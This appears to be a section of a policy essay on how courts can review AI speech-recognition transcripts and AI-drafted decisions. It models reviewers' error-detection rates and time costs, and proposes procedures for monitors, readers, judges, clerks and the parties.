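Two full readings of the machine's draft take about 15 hours. The National Court Reporters Association's *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that an average person needs four hours to transcribe an hour of audio. At that rate, transcribing this six-hour hearing would take 24 hours, so reading the draft twice would still save about nine hours. For a ten-day trial, two readings would take about 150 hours, which is nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person. A reporter could finish within Indiana's 45-day limit only if they had little other work.

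Readers also introduce errors. If each reader wrongly changes one correct word in 2,000, every reading adds about 29 errors. The first reader then leaves 259 errors, and a second who finds half of them but adds another 29 leaves 158.

These totals treat every error alike. A court could give more weight to errors that change the meaning, such as a dropped "not", a wrong date or a ruling recorded as "sustained" when the judge said "overruled". It should also count answers attributed to the wrong speaker. In the study of doctors' dictation, nearly 6 per cent of the errors in the software's drafts were clinically significant. Suppose 60 of the 1,152 errors here, or about 5 per cent, change the meaning, and the court considers each as bad as 20 minor ones.

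| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors found, out of 1,092 | 85% | 70% |
| Meaning-changing errors found, out of 60 | 40% | 90% |
| All errors found | 83% | 71% |
| Minor errors left | 164 | 328 |
| Meaning-changing errors left | 36 | 6 |
| Weighted errors left | 884 | 448 |

Reader A has the better detection rate but leaves about twice as much harm. A court that ranked its staff by total corrections would reward the wrong person. The weight of 20 is a policy choice, and a litigant whose case depends on one sentence might choose a much higher weight.

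A court can also work backwards from the number of serious errors it is willing to tolerate. If the draft has *s* of them per 10,000 words and the court will accept *t*, reviewers have to find at least

*d* = 1 − *t* / *s*

of them. Sixty in 57,600 words is 10.4 per 10,000. To get down to one per 10,000, reviewers need a detection rate of 90 per cent for serious errors. A single reader who finds 80 per cent leaves 12, about twice as many as that standard allows. A second reader who finds half of those leaves six, which is still very slightly too many.

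A full second reading means checking six hours of audio to find six errors. The second reader could replay only the passages that matter most, such as disputed testimony, rulings and the judge's instructions. If a quarter of the hearing contains three-quarters of the remaining serious errors, the second reader has nine to look for in an hour and a half of audio. Finding half of them would leave seven or eight in the whole transcript, compared with six after a full second reading. The benefit depends on choosing the right passages, so the parties should have a say in which ones are replayed.

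### A procedure for transcripts

The person in the courtroom should do only what nobody can do later, such as asking a witness to repeat an answer.

Before the hearing, the monitor tests every microphone and loads the names of the parties, lawyers and witnesses into the software, along with any unusual terms the lawyers expect to use. The monitor also records who is sitting at which microphone, so that the software's speaker labels are correct at the start.

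During the hearing, the monitor listens for speech that the recording has not captured and interrupts when necessary. If a lawyer moves to another microphone, the monitor corrects the label. When somebody mentions a new name, the monitor asks for the spelling at the next pause. The monitor also keeps log notes as usual. If something sounds doubtful, they press a key to mark the time and go back to listening.

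The monitor doesn't correct the text live, because that would take too much time away from listening. Hiding the running text from the monitor might be best, since a visible mistake is tempting to fix. If the judge wants to hear an earlier answer, the monitor can search the draft to find the place and play the recording, so that nobody relies on unchecked words.

Reviewers check the wording after the hearing. The court saves an unalterable copy of the machine's draft so that it can later count the errors they caught. The first reader skims the speaker labels without the audio, which takes a few minutes and should catch errors such as a closing argument attributed to the judge. The reader then goes through the whole recording, starting with the places the monitor marked, while the reader is most alert. The reader takes breaks and has no other duties during this work. The reader marks words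 that remain unclear as inaudible, because a plausible guess would look like testimony.

The second reader reviews the important passages. Where the first reader was unsure, the second should listen to the recording and type the words before seeing the draft, because people tend to hear what they have just read. If the two versions differ, both readers listen again and mark the passage as disputed if they still disagree.

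For the hearing above, one full reading and a targeted second one take about ten hours. A court that needed transcripts of five such days a week would need about 50 hours of reading, more than one full-time job. It would have to fund this work separately from the monitor's job, or the monitor would end up reading transcripts between exhibits.

The certificate could then list the software used, who listened to which parts of the recording and which passages remain unclear, instead of only declaring the result correct. A reporter who signs it takes responsibility for work that he or she can verify.

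A random audit would show whether the procedure meets the court's standard. If an auditor checks about 30,000 words (a little over three hours of speech) from many transcripts and finds no serious errors, the court can be about 95 per cent confident that the serious error rate is below one per 10,000 words. This assumes that the auditor misses nothing and that errors don't cluster in a few bad hearings.

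The parties get the last check. Indiana already has a rule on correcting a transcript, Rule 32 in the list that vLex gives. A workable process would run as follows:

1. The court sends both sides the transcript and the recording, with links from each line to the matching audio. People without lawyers get both free of charge.
2. A party who finds an error gives the time in the recording and the words that he or she hears.
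3. A reader who has not seen the proposed wording types out what is audible. If that matches the party's version and the other side agrees, the court corrects the text.
4. If they don't agree, the judge listens and decides, and the transcript shows both readings.
5. The court logs every correction, so that it can see which kinds of error its own readers miss.

The court should also accept late corrections, because a lawyer may not see that a word matters until the appeal. But it shouldn't count on the parties to find many errors. Stephen Embry, a lawyer writing for Above the Law, says that lawyers often find this review boring and do it while multitasking, or pass it to a colleague who wasn't there.

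### A procedure for draft decisions

A judge who starts with the draft sees the case as the software has arranged it. The procedure therefore begins with the parties' own documents. For a contested motion, it could go like this:

1. The court decides in advance which kinds of order may start from an AI draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the level of oversight to the stakes, because people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them when there are many. A court might allow drafts for routine scheduling orders and forbid them for decisions about custody or liberty.
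2. The judge reads the submissions and the key evidence with the draft still locked.
3. The judge writes a few lines on the likely outcome, the main reason for it and any fact that could change it. The software then unlocks the draft.
4. If the draft reaches a different result, the judge goes back to the file to settle the point. The draft's own explanation is a poor guide, since Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.
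5. A law clerk opens every cited case and checks each quotation against the source. The clerk also lists the arguments in the submissions and ticks off those that the draft answers, because an omitted argument leaves no trace on the page.
6. The judge edits and signs. The system keeps the judge's first note, the original draft and the final order.

Deciding first does not eliminate the problem, as the trial with pictures of meals showed. It also takes time, and a judge under pressure will want to skip the second and third steps.

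The court therefore has to reserve the time before it schedules the work. Suppose the judge needs 45 minutes to read the submissions, 10 to write the note, and 30 to compare and edit the draft, for a total of 85 minutes. The clerk needs another 36 minutes to check twelve citations at three minutes each. Without a draft, the judge might spend the same 45 minutes reading and 90 minutes writing. The software would then save the judge 50 minutes, all of it writing time.

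A four-hour block then has room for two such motions, with some time to spare. If the court scheduled twelve because the drafts were ready, the judge would have 20 minutes for each, less than half the time the submissions alone require. When an emergency hearing takes up the block, the court should postpone the decisions and still allow the full time for each.

Time stamps can help to enforce this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention. An order that a judge approved 90 seconds after opening a long draft would be hard to defend, but a long interval proves little, because the judge may have been doing something else. Test drafts are more informative. The court could prepare them from cases it has already decided, insert an invented quotation or remove an argument, and count how many of these errors its judges and clerks find. This would measure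 only mistakes with a clear answer, since no test can establish how much weight a judge should have given to a witness.

In another design, the judge writes the decision, and the software compares it with the case file and points out factual questions that the decision doesn't address. The judge therefore forms an independent view before seeing the software's output. The Commission's examples suggest that such a tool could avoid the high-risk duties if it doesn't assess credibility or suggest answers. It would save no writing time, so it offers little to a court whose main problem is a backlog. But for decisions that depend heavily on discretion, it comes closer to Green's view that people should decide alone unless research shows that an algorithm improves their decisions.

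### Who should keep the record

The procedure for transcripts applies once a court has chosen software over a stenographer. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents stenographers, disputes that choice. It argues that a stenographer can certify the proceedings from first-hand knowledge and deliver a full day's transcript shortly after the hearing ends. It also warns that people can alter digital recordings without leaving obvious traces.

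The Association represents the workers whom the software would replace, and its 2023 paper relies on error rates from older speech recognition. Its argument about speed is harder to dismiss, because a lawyer who needs today's testimony for tomorrow's cross-examination can't wait for ten hours of reading. But a stenographer can only help a court that can find and afford one. In March 2026, the National Court Reporters Association (2026) announced a bill in Congress that would set up oversight of AI transcription in courts and a task force to study its effects. The task force would include judicial officials and court reporting professionals, but the announcement doesn't mention including litigants or researchers on human error.

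Embry proposes a compromise, mainly for depositions, where lawyers question witnesses outside court. A neutral observer would attend, keep order and then review the machine's draft. The observer would need less training than a stenographer, so more people could do the job. Having heard the testimony, the observer would also notice some errors that a stranger would miss, and neither side could accuse them of bias. However, employers might see the observer with a screen and expect live corrections as well. The observer would also still need to spend hours listening afterwards, because memory alone didn't help the doctors find most of the remaining errors in their own dictation.

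A court could also make the recording the official record and treat any transcript as an aid to finding passages, so a wrong word in the transcript would have no legal force. The Association opposes relying on recordings, but it lists the minimum a court would need: signs that recording is in progress, judges who remind people to speak clearly, well-placed microphones and a dedicated monitor.

The work would move from the trial court to everyone who uses the record later. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through the day's testimony in four hours, while listening takes six. If producing a reviewed transcript takes ten hours of work and saves each user two, the time saved makes up for the time spent once five people need to go through the whole hearing. An appeal with three judges, their clerks and lawyers on both sides easily reaches that number. Most hearings never go to appeal,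 and for those the recording and an unchecked draft may be enough.

These proposals can coexist because hearings have different requirements. A court could keep its stenographers for trials in which lawyers need an accurate text the same day, record everything else with a person monitoring in the room, and pay for a full review only when somebody requests a transcript. When the text and the audio conflict, the audio should prevail. This arrangement depends on the recording, so the first duty of the person in the room would still be to make sure the microphones work.
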